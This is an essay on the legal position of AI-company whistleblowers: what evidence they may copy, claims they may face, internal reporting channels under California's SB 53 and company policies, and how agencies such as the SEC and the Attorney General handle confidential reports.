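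Most of these employees were suing over discrimination, and none reported a danger to the public. But Bashant relied on *O'Day* in a case about bank fraud, and a judge applying SB 53 would probably consider much the same factors.

### Test reports, code and weights

An engineer who wants to warn a federal official that a new model helps novices grow a dangerous virus could fairly easily justify copying the test report. She had legitimate access to it because she worked on the test, it is direct evidence of what she is reporting, and only the official would receive it. She could probably also justify copying a few messages in which managers discussed the result before the release, because they show what the company knew. Copying the annex with the prompts that defeated the safeguards is harder to justify if the official can understand the failure without it.

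An employee's job also affects how a court would view a search for evidence. The Sixth Circuit distinguished between an employee who comes across a document by chance and one who searches for it. Erhart could answer that searching was his job. A safety researcher could often say the same, but a chip engineer who searched the company's messages for the word "unsafe" could not.

Copying a code repository is much worse. One command can copy every file and the record of all past changes, so taking everything is easier than choosing files. An engineer who did this would be in nearly the same position as Cafasso, with thousands of files she had never read and no explanation for why she took most of them. If she suspects that someone switched off a safety monitor before a release, she needs the file that controls the monitor and the record of who changed it and when.

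An employee almost never needs to copy model weights to report a danger. An official could not identify the danger by reading the weights, and would need expensive computers and skilled staff to run the model. Records of the tests show what the model did. The weights themselves matter in unusual cases, for example if an employee suspects that the company released a different model from the one it tested. Even then, she could record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and let the agency demand the weights from the company. The agency could use the hash to check that it had received the right file.

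Copying logs of users' conversations carries a different risk, because the logs may contain personal information. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc* (2020), the Southern District of California held that California's trade secret statute displaced the bank's claims for conversion, negligence, fraud and disloyalty so far as they concerned business information. The bank could not use those claims to avoid proving that the information was a trade secret. But it could still pursue the claims over the personal information of customers and employees, such as a spreadsheet of social security numbers that Erhart had emailed to his mother for safekeeping.

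This helps employees of AI companies in California. If other judges follow Bashant, a company could not sue for conversion, as Unum did in Massachusetts, when an employee copies a test report. It would have to bring a trade secret claim, which the federal immunity may defeat, or rely on the confidentiality agreement or another statute. An employee who copied users' private conversations with a chatbot would be exposed to all the claims that survived against Erhart, so she should leave out users' names and any conversations she does not need.

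Before copying anything, an employee could describe the files to a lawyer, who can tell her which ones would prove her claim. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for technology and AI workers, recommends reporting through a lawyer or an official channel to avoid breaking trade secret law, but it gives no advice on how much to copy.

### Claims over computer access

The trade secret immunity in the U.S. Code does not cover unlawful access to files. But under *Van Buren*, a safety researcher does not violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by collecting evidence from a folder her account can open.

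The Supreme Court described access as a gate that is either up or down, but its decision did not settle whether a contract or policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can. A company might therefore argue that an engineer lacked access to a folder that her account could open but that a written policy reserved for another team. Former employees face much greater legal risk. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man whose associates used a current employee's login after the company had revoked their own.

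Deleting files is also risky. BofI accused Erhart of erasing hundreds of files from his work laptop, and sued under a part of the Act that covers damage to computers, not the part at issue in *Van Buren*. An employee who wipes her laptop to hide what she copied could therefore face a federal claim even if the copying was defensible, and would look guilty to a jury. Bashant did not decide in 2017 whether being a whistleblower is a defence under the Act, because neither side had properly argued the point.

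The broader California statute, Penal Code § 502, is riskier for an employee who still has a login. It exempts acts that are reasonably necessary for the employee's work. The exemption should cover reading a test report, but probably not sending it to a personal email account.

Such a claim can be expensive for an employee. BofI's chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, sued Erhart in state court for copying Garrabrants's personal information, keeping it and sending it to regulators. The jury awarded Garrabrants $1,502 for invasion of privacy, receiving stolen property and unauthorised computer access. The trial judge then ordered Erhart to pay $1,314,260 in legal fees, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Garrabrants v. Erhart*.

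The appeal court reversed the whole judgment in December 2023. Proskauer's *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2024) explains that the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that Erhart needed to believe the documents might be lost or destroyed if he left them at the bank. An employee's fear of deletion is therefore useful evidence, but she can have a defence without it, at least for those claims.

### Copyright claims

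Copyright is usually a smaller threat to someone who gives a document to a regulator. Her fair use defence depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much she copied and the effect on the work's market. It counts against her that an internal test report is unpublished and that she may have copied all of it. But she copied it to inform an official, not for profit, and the copying does little market harm because nobody sells test reports.

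The limited remedies also make such a suit unattractive. A US company must register its work before it can sue. If an employee copied an unpublished work before its registration, the company cannot recover legal fees or statutory damages, which can otherwise reach $150,000 per work. It would have to prove that it lost money or that the employee profited, which is difficult after a confidential report. It could still ask a court to order the return of the copies.

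In *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* (2004), a federal court in San Jose rejected an attempt to use copyright against leaked evidence of a technical problem. Students had published internal emails about flaws in Diebold's voting machines, and the company demanded that internet providers remove the emails. Judge Jeremy Fogel held that no reasonable copyright owner could have believed that copyright protected the parts about those flaws. An employee who copied a whole code repository would have a much weaker fair use argument, because code is a commercial product and she would have taken all of it. It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, since a training process produces them rather than a human author.

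### The argument over strict rules

Employers argue that a generous exception would make confidentiality agreements almost worthless, because any employee who expected a dispute could stockpile files and later describe herself as a whistleblower. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal judge in Virginia applying California law ruled that employees may not "pilfer a wheelbarrow full of an employer's proprietary documents" just because the documents might support a report. The Sixth Circuit also worried about employees taking documents as "potential future ammunition".

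The argument is stronger for AI companies than for an insurer or a bank. A copy of a training method on a home computer is much easier to steal than the original, even if the employee is honest. Linwei Ding took Google's secrets by moving files to a personal account, and a company that sees an employee do this cannot tell whether they are a whistleblower or a spy. It has to respond to both in the same way, at least at first.

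Whistleblowers reply that nobody knows in advance which documents will matter. Erhart's case supports them. In 2020 Judge Bashant sorted Erhart's suspicions into fourteen categories, and before the trial she rejected his claim under California's whistleblower statute on four of them. Erhart was a trained auditor, and a software engineer cannot be expected to predict any better than he did which suspicions will hold up in court. An employee who copies too little may also leave the company with the only proof, and the company may then deny that it exists.

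An employee's uncertainty about which documents matter is a good reason for courts to judge necessity by what she knew when she copied a document, and to forgive her for copying a few that turned out to be irrelevant. It does not justify taking files she never opened, because it does not excuse her from reading them.

Regulators could reduce the need for copying by acting quickly. An employee who writes down the names, dates and locations of the important files can give the list to an agency, which can demand that the company preserve the files. Destroying them to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. But the company will also learn from the demand that someone has reported it, and if only a few people have opened those files, it will have a good idea who.

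## What happens when the report stays inside the company?

Reporting a danger internally exposes a company's secrets less than any other route, because the report goes to people who are already allowed to see them. But the report does no good unless those people act on it, and the employee needs some assurance that they won't punish her. SB 53 and the companies' own policies provide only part of that assurance.

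### Why an internal report spreads the least

Suppose an engineer finds in a test that a new model helps novices grow a dangerous virus, and she tells her research director. If the director is entitled to see the test report, the engineer hasn't disclosed a trade secret without consent, so she needs no immunity. She also doesn't need to copy the report, because she can tell the director where it is on the company's systems.

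This advantage shrinks if the recipient isn't entitled to see the material. For example, a company may restrict a training method to one research team, so that even a compliance officer isn't allowed to see it. Anonymous hotlines also often run on another firm's software. Anthropic uses NAVEX, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). An employee who uses such a hotline should describe the danger briefly, say where the evidence is and leave out the method.

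California law protects many internal reports. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that § 1102.5 protects an employee even if the boss she tells already knows about the violation. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 federal law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme, is narrower. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who tells only her manager that the company deceived investors about a safety test can't rely on the Act if he fires her.

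### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Under the policy (OpenAI, 2024), staff could report to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The policy forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously, and some kinds of report went directly to the board's audit committee. OpenAI promised to investigate alleged misconduct, but referred concerns about product launches and other business decisions to the teams in charge of them. A warning about a lawful but dangerous release could therefore have gone to the people who had approved the release.

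In January 2026, OpenAI replaced those three pages with a 13-page policy with a separate category for AI safety concerns, which employees can raise whether or not anyone has broken a rule (OpenAI, 2026). They can take such a concern to the Compliance team, openly or through the hotline. Compliance reviews it with experts and may pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

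OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It is meant to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. In the virus example, the managers had read the test report before approving the release, so Compliance could close the matter without asking whether they were right. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that the policy offers no appeal and no direct path to the board committee.

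The main text of the new policy also doesn't repeat the ban on identifying anonymous reporters. Instead, OpenAI says it has no access to the hotline metadata that could reveal who they are. That helps, but if only four people saw a test result, a report about it narrows the search to those four even without the metadata.

Both versions list outside recipients, including the SEC and two federal employment agencies. The 2026 version adds Congress and the California attorney general's hotline, which OpenAI recommends for reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. Employees don't have to tell the company first.

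The company is less clear about documents. In 2024 it said it did not prohibit staff from providing "documents or other information" to agencies. The new section on outside reports mentions only reporting concerns and providing information, and another section lists taking documents outside the company's IT system as theft "unless protected by law". Employees must therefore work out for themselves when the law protects copying, and courts disagree about that. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures.

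Anthropic's policy, published in December 2025, is narrower and covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI, reports go to Jared Kaplan, the executive who then oversaw that framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern him. Both are co-founders, so neither is independent of management. Anthropic did commit to check compliance through internal and external reviews, which AIWI says no other leading developer had publicly done.

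Because the policy depends on the framework, if Anthropic drops a promise from the framework, staff can no longer report a breach of that promise under the policy. Staff have other routes for some concerns. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. Other misconduct falls under policies that the company had not published by December 2025.

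In January 2026 AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. Google said in a survey response, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since added a process for reporting safety issues internally. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published the same day in September 2026, sets out how the company will investigate and disclose cases of models behaving in unintended ways. This could reduce the pressure to leak, since a company that publishes an incident itself can remove the secrets first. But the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't help an employee whose incident OpenAI leaves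 out.

### The channel that SB 53 requires

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to provide an internal channel. The duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Section 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code, in FindLaw's text, requires four things of them:

- A covered employee must be able to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 anonymously, as long as she believes in good faith that there is one.
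- The company must update her every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
- At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
- If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share it does not extend to that person.

The quarterly report to directors is probably the most valuable of these, because it means a warning can't lawfully stop with a middle manager. But a company can finish testing a model and release it in much less than three months. The protection against accused officers is also limited, because the statute lets the company withhold the report from them but doesn't require it to.

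SB 53 requires the process to be "reasonable" but doesn't define the word. LawAI points out that a company could have the channel run by its legal team, or even by an executive who might be the subject of a report. It also warns that companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, and that SB 53 does not expressly forbid them to try. OpenAI's policy doesn't limit the hotline to covered employees, which makes each user somewhat harder to identify.

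An employee can also use the channel properly and still lack protection. She needs only good faith to submit a report, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports. If she sincerely but unreasonably misreads a test result, the company must accept her report, but she may have no claim under SB 53 if it finds out who she is and dismisses her. Even when her report is well founded, anonymity makes retaliation harder to prove. She would have to show that the report contributed to her dismissal, and the company could answer that it never knew she wrote it.

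AIWI found that OpenAI's 2026 policy does not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors or a separate process for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee reading the policy would not know to expect it and so could not tell if the company had failed to do it.

### Evidence from 30 earlier whistleblowers

There is little data on how internal reports turn out at AI companies, so researchers have looked at other industries. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports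 and academic work.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported internally and half externally. By their last report, at least 83 per cent had gone to an outside party, so at least 10 of the 15 who started inside the organisation later went outside it.

Whistleblowers faced retaliation in between 57 and 67 per cent of the 30 cases, most often harassment or dismissal. The figure is a range because the sources left some cases unclear. In at least 40 per cent of cases, doubt that anyone would act on a report discouraged reporting. Only four whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

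These figures are very weak evidence of how often internal reporting works. If an engineer warns her director and the director delays the release, she doesn't appear in the news or on a list of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only successful and well-known cases. The sample is also small. Even if it had been drawn at random from all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 39 to 73 per cent.

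The organisations also differed from AI developers. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, and 43 per cent of the cases came from government. An AI company may have only a handful of people working on biological risks, which makes an anonymous report easier to trace. But its engineers can often find another well-paid job quickly, so dismissal may cost them less, apart from any equity they lose. The study is good evidence that people who first report internally often go on to report externally, which Beri and Baker say other research has also found, but it can't provide a retaliation rate for OpenAI or Anthropic.

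### Should employees report internally first?

Companies have a reasonable case for hearing about a problem first. OpenAI says that safety concerns often take a great deal of context to evaluate, and a colleague who knows the model can quickly spot a false alarm. A company can stop a release the same day, while California's attorney general, as LawAI notes, has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. Internal reporting also keeps trade secrets inside the company.

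The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, however, according to Transformer. The argument hardly applies to a law that protects internal reports, because they don't reveal secrets to anyone outside the company.

The people who receive an internal report may have reasons to bury it. A product manager who has promised a launch date is a poor judge of whether to delay the launch. Company lawyers owe their duty to the company, and AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center's warning that these lawyers needn't pass a complaint on to the government. Reporting internally also gives the company time to prepare a case against the employee before any official has heard from her.

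AIWI cites SEC figures that seem to support this. About 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, compared with 95 per cent of the people in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. The figures describe different populations, so they give only a rough indication that retaliation is about six times as likely for people who reported internally first. The likely reason is that an employer can't punish someone for a confidential report it doesn't know about.

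Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said that her objections played no part in the dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right.

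Reporting internally first is sensible when managers may not know about the problem and there is time to fix it. It makes much less sense when they already know and have decided to go ahead, or are breaking the law themselves. Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's policy requires an employee to report internally first. She can also report internally and externally at the same time. For a securities violation, also reporting to the SEC would secure the Dodd-Frank protection that an internal report alone does not.

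AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern, and some services offer anonymous technical advice. An employee who reports internally should keep a note of the date, the recipient and the general subject, without technical details.

### When raising risks is the job

Safety researchers are paid to point out dangers, and some employers have argued that a warning given as part of someone's job, which lawyers call duty speech, is not whistleblowing. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect a Los Angeles prosecutor who had criticised a search warrant in a memo to his superiors, because he wrote the memo as part of his duties. The ruling concerns the constitutional rights of government employees, but private employers have made similar arguments under employment statutes.

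California rejected the argument in § 1102.5, which protects a report of lawbreaking whether or not making it is part of the employee's job. Section 1107.1 has no such wording. A covered employee can still rely on § 1102.5 when she reports a violation of SB 53, but not when she reports a danger that breaks no law. The engineer who tested the virus model reported a danger of that kind, and the company hired her to tell her managers about dangerous results.

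The company could argue that the legislature knew how to protect duty speech and chose not to in § 1107.1. This is weak, because covered employees are by definition people whose job involves dealing with safety risks. If reports made as part of the job did not count, the section would protect almost none of them when they reported the risks it covers.

Proof is likely to be a bigger obstacle. A tester may send her manager a dozen worrying results a month, all in the same format. If the company dismisses her after the twelfth, it can say that it saw an ordinary test result, not a protected report, and that it dismissed her for being slow or difficult to work with. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal business channels, but its policy makes retaliation harder to prove by excluding "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. A manager who thinks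 a tester exaggerates risks could say so in her performance review and call it honest feedback.

Some safety staff also talk to outsiders as part of their job. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for an outside investigation of one of the company's incidents. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with the investigators, while OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information.

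A tester can more easily prove that she gave a serious warning if she sends it separately from her routine results. She could address it to someone with authority over her and state that she is reporting a specific and substantial danger under SB 53. It would then be hard for the company to claim that it mistook the warning for routine work.

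## What must an agency do with the secrets it receives?

A federal official who leaks a company's trade secret commits a crime, and both federal and California law let agencies keep a whistleblower's report out of public records. These rules work well against deliberate publication but do much less to prevent hacking or a leak from Congress. They also don't ensure that anyone acts on the report.

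### The crime of leaking a company's secrets

The federal Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for any officer or employee of the United States to disclose protected business information learned on the job, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The maximum penalty is a fine and a year in prison, and the official must also lose their job. The Defend Trade Secrets Act is a separate law that mainly lets owners of trade secrets sue.

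The protection extends well beyond trade secrets to anything that relates to a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", so it probably covers a whole test report, even the parts that are only embarrassing. If an engineer sends such a report to a federal official who works on biological weapons, the official may show it to colleagues who need it to assess the danger, but commits a crime if he sends it to a friend at a rival laboratory.

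Prosecutors must prove that the official knew the law or agency policy forbade the disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors. An official who carelessly leaves the report on an unsecured laptop does not commit this crime. Cases are also rare. TRAC, a research organisation that tracks federal prosecutions, lists two under this section in fiscal year 2026, though its count may not cover the whole year. The low number could mean that officials seldom leak, or that investigators rarely identify those who do.

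The Act covers a few groups outside government, such as company employees formally assigned to an agency, but not ordinary contractors. An agency that hires an outside biologist to read the engineer's findings should therefore require him by contract to keep them confidential. The Act also doesn't cover state officials.

### Public requests for the report

Anyone, including a competitor, can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 lets the agency refuse if the records contain trade secrets, or confidential commercial information that came from someone outside the federal government.

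"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning under FOIA than in a company's lawsuit. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, a guide to the case law, explains that the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court influential on FOIA, limits the term to secrets used in making a product. In 2001 that court held that airbags' features and performance were not trade secrets because they described only the finished product. By the same reasoning, a training method is a trade secret, but a model's score on a biological weapons test probably isn't.

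Protection for test results therefore depends on the category of confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court widened that category in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, which SCOTUSblog summarises. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual grocery shops received through the food stamp programme. Since 1974 courts had often asked whether a release would substantially harm a company's competitive position. The Supreme Court dropped that test by six votes to three. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The justices left open whether the assurance is necessary.

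The exemption probably covers a whistleblower's report, even though the owner of the information didn't send it and the agency promised the owner nothing. An employee is a "person" outside the government, and the D.C. Circuit held in 1980 that the information need not concern the supplier's own business. An agency that invites confidential reports has also given an assurance of privacy, although to the employee rather than the owner. The owner can easily show that it kept the material private, since courts look for restricted access, confidentiality markings and signed agreements.

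A safety report is less certain to count as commercial. In a dispute over nuclear power plants, the D.C. Circuit agreed that safety reports were commercial because their release could affect the utilities' fortunes. But in 2021 a federal judge in New York declined to treat information about Volkswagen's compliance programme as commercial, and a Washington court held in 2013 that harm to a company's reputation is not enough. The agency would therefore find it harder to withhold a memo showing that managers ignored a failed test than a description of the model's design. It could often rely on other exemptions, though, such as those for open investigations and confidential sources.

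Since 2016 an agency may withhold information only if it also expects the release to harm an interest that the exemption protects. The appeals court in New York requires harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, which brings back part of the test that the Supreme Court rejected. A federal court in San Francisco held in 2019 that the loss of secrecy is enough harm, a rule that an AI company would prefer.

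If the agency responds to the tip by testing the model itself, the results may get less protection than the tip did. Exemption 4 doesn't cover information that the government generates. In 1969, a court held that the exemption did not cover the results of the Veterans Administration's hearing aid tests, because only the hearing aids had come from outside the government. In 2004, however, the Ninth Circuit held that it did cover inspectors' observations of a company's raisins. A federal laboratory's test of an AI model's biological weapons capabilities looks more like the hearing aid case, though the results could reveal details of the model that only the developer knew.

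### How a company can stop a release

Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to, as the Fifth Circuit has explained. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA itself gives a company no right to block a release. A company can instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies' decisions. According to FOIA Wiki's *Reverse FOIA Lawsuits*, the company must then cite another law that forbids the disclosure, which for business secrets is usually the Trade Secrets Act.

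Before 2019, the D.C. Circuit treated the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least everything that Exemption 4 covered. An agency that could withhold a company's secret therefore had to withhold it, unless another law authorised the release. The *Argus Leader* decision may have changed this by making the exemption broader than the Act. If so, an agency can withhold some confidential information that the Act does not forbid it to release. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, left the question open in 2022.

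Companies can also challenge how an agency shares their information. In *Venetian Casino v. EEOC* (2008), a casino objected to a policy that let staff at the EEOC, the federal employment discrimination agency, show an employer's confidential material to potential plaintiffs without first telling the employer. The D.C. Circuit barred the agency from applying that policy to the casino's information.

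A company can sue to block the release of its document only if it learns in time that the agency has the document and may release it. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify the submitter of confidential business information before releasing it. When the document came from a whistleblower, the submitter is the employee rather than the company. If the agency asks the company whether the material is secret, it reveals that someone made a report. The safest course is usually to refuse the request for the document under the exemptions for investigations, without contacting the company.

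### Compensation if the government publishes a secret

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay its owner for destroying it. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. The company sued over a 1978 law that let the agency disclose much of that data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

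The result depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for material that a company marked as a trade secret, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the government disclosed it. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted before 1972, when there was no guarantee, or after the 1978 change, when it knew what the new law allowed. The Court did not regard the Trade Secrets Act as a guarantee to companies.

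If an employee gave an agency an AI company's training method and the agency published it, the company would have a respectable but untested claim. The agency made the company no promise, which weakens the claim. But the company did not choose to hand over the method, whereas Monsanto chose to submit its later data in return for permission to sell a product. In either case, the usual remedy is money after publication, not an order preventing it. Money might compensate the company, but it would not protect the public if the published material helped someone build a weapon.

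### California's rules under SB 53

State officials are subject to different rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to FOIA:

- reports of critical safety incidents sent to the Office of Emergency Services
- developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally
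- covered employees' reports under the Act's whistleblower chapter

The exemption applies to a covered employee's whole report, so officials don't have to decide which paragraphs are commercial. But it doesn't apply to reports from other employees. If a chip engineer who isn't a covered employee tells the Attorney General that her company broke its published safety framework, her protection comes from § 1102.5, and the exemption doesn't apply to her letter. The Attorney General could probably still withhold the letter under the general exemption for complaints and investigations.

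An exemption only lets officials refuse a records request. SB 53 sets no penalty for an official who leaks a report. A company whose report leaked could try to sue under California's trade secret statute, which defines "person" to include government agencies, but it would first have to find the source of the leak.

The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. This duty is weak because officials can consider the risks and still send the full report, without removing the training method or getting the recipient to promise secrecy. The list also omits the risk of exposing the employee, although the rules for the Attorney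 General's annual summary do include her confidentiality.

SB 53 also protects developers' submissions better than whistleblowers' reports. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict developers' reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and must protect them from unauthorised access. The Act has no equivalent rule for a covered employee's report, which may describe the same model in more detail.

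Each transfer can change a secret's legal protection. California's Legislature has its own public records law, so the exemption may not apply to a copy there. A copy sent to a federal agency comes under FOIA, where it is probably safer because the Department of Justice counts state governments among the "persons" whose information Exemption 4 can protect.

A covered employee can also call the whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already ran under Labor Code § 1102.7. The Attorney General refers calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. LawAI criticises California's outside channels for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality. That is slightly too strong for the hotline, because § 1102.7 requires officials to keep the caller's identity and information confidential during the initial review, though it sets no rule for what happens afterwards. A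 caller would be wise to describe the danger in general terms and ask how to send documents securely.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. Both summaries must be anonymised and aggregated, and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because there are so few large developers, even a total can reveal something about an individual report. If the Attorney General reported a single warning about biological weapons, for example, people at the company concerned might recognise it.

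### The SEC's anonymous filing system

The SEC has a more developed way of receiving anonymous reports. An employee can file one through a lawyer without telling the agency who she is, and still qualify for an award:

1. She completes the SEC's form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to her lawyer.
2. The lawyer verifies her identity, reviews the form and submits the information without her name.
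3. The lawyer keeps the signed original. If the SEC suspects that she knowingly lied, it can demand the original, and the lawyer must hand it over within seven days.
4. If the SEC decides to pay her an award, she must identify herself before she receives the money.

When an employee reports anonymously through a lawyer, investigators can ask the lawyer what a document means, which they can't do when a tip comes directly from an unknown person. The lawyer can also remove irrelevant secrets before filing, and the employee's signature discourages false accusations.

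The SEC generally may not disclose information that could reveal a whistleblower's identity, unless it must give that information to a defendant in a public proceeding. It may share the information with certain other authorities, but US agencies that receive it must also keep it confidential. California's SB 53 has no similar rule for reports that the state passes on.

This arrangement depends on lawyers being willing to take the cases. Many do so for a share of the award, which is available only if the SEC's action leads to an order to pay more than $1 million. A report about a lawful but dangerous model produces no penalty and therefore no award, so the engineer would have to pay a lawyer herself or find one who works for free. A report to the SEC must also concern a possible securities violation. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes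 AI workers trying to make their concerns fit securities law because they had no dedicated protection. That was before SB 53, but many workers whom SB 53 doesn't cover are still in that position.

### Where a secret can escape, or go to waste

Congress is the least secure of the official recipients. An employee may want to go there because committees can hold hearings and demand documents from companies. But the Trade Secrets Act probably does not cover members of Congress, and the Constitution protects them from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put them in its public record. A senator could do the same with a training method, though a quiet leak is more likely. The Washington Post got the 2024 letter about OpenAI's confidentiality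 agreements from a source in Congress.

Agencies often need to share reports with each other. The Attorney General's lawyers may not know whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, while a federal biologist could tell quickly. But each agency that receives a report adds more readers and another computer system from which secrets could leak. The biologist needs only the instructions, so forwarding the whole file would expose the company's training method and the names of its staff for no benefit.

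Government computer systems also attract hackers. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and took companies' unpublished results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. In 2015 the federal personnel office disclosed the theft of background check records on about 21.5 million people. A store of reports from AI companies would interest foreign intelligence services for the same reasons the companies' own systems do. The Trade Secrets Act punishes officials who disclose secrets but not agencies that fail to secure them, so it offers little protection against such thefts.

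Agencies may also lack people who can understand a report. Beri and Baker say the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort them. That is about two or three tips per employee every working day. An AI office would receive far fewer, but each might take an expert days to assess. LawAI says that California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services both need access to specialised expertise. Without it, officials may dismiss a serious warning, or ask the employee for more secret material than a specialist would need.

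An employee may disclose a secret in a warning that nobody has the power to act on. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. If the engineer reports that her company lawfully released a model that helps novices grow a virus, the Attorney General can forward her report but may have no grounds to intervene. If the release broke the company's published safety framework, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. She should therefore describe any broken commitment along with the danger.

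### A dedicated office for AI reports

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, recommended a government office or secure hotline for AI whistleblowers. They expected that officials would otherwise have no clear chain of command for processing a report and getting it to decision-makers. They also expected the office or hotline to reduce companies' risk of a leak and make whistleblowers more confident that someone would use the information they had risked their careers to provide. SB 53 adopted only part of this idea, by opening an existing hotline to covered employees. The European Union went further in November 2025 with an online tool for anonymous reports to its AI Office, as LexBlog reports.

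The Institute for Law & AI wants a formal process in federal law, and notes that statutes on railroad and trucking safety often direct an agency to create one. It suggests using an agency experienced in handling sensitive information about AI security. In 2025 it proposed the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then responsible for gathering reports from AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on safety reporting, would also send confidential incident reports to Commerce.

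Beri and Baker recommend that the office accept anonymous tips online or through a lawyer, protect whistleblowers' identities with strong computer security, and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. This advice could also protect secrets, since an adviser could tell an employee which documents to leave out of her tip.

They also want to pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the SEC does, and possibly more than its 10 to 30 per cent because AI employees may give up lucrative careers. This would do little under present law, because 30 per cent of the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $300,000, far less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose at OpenAI. Larger penalties would make the rewards more useful, but might also encourage employees to attach every document they can find to strengthen a claim, so the office would need clear rules on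 what to send.

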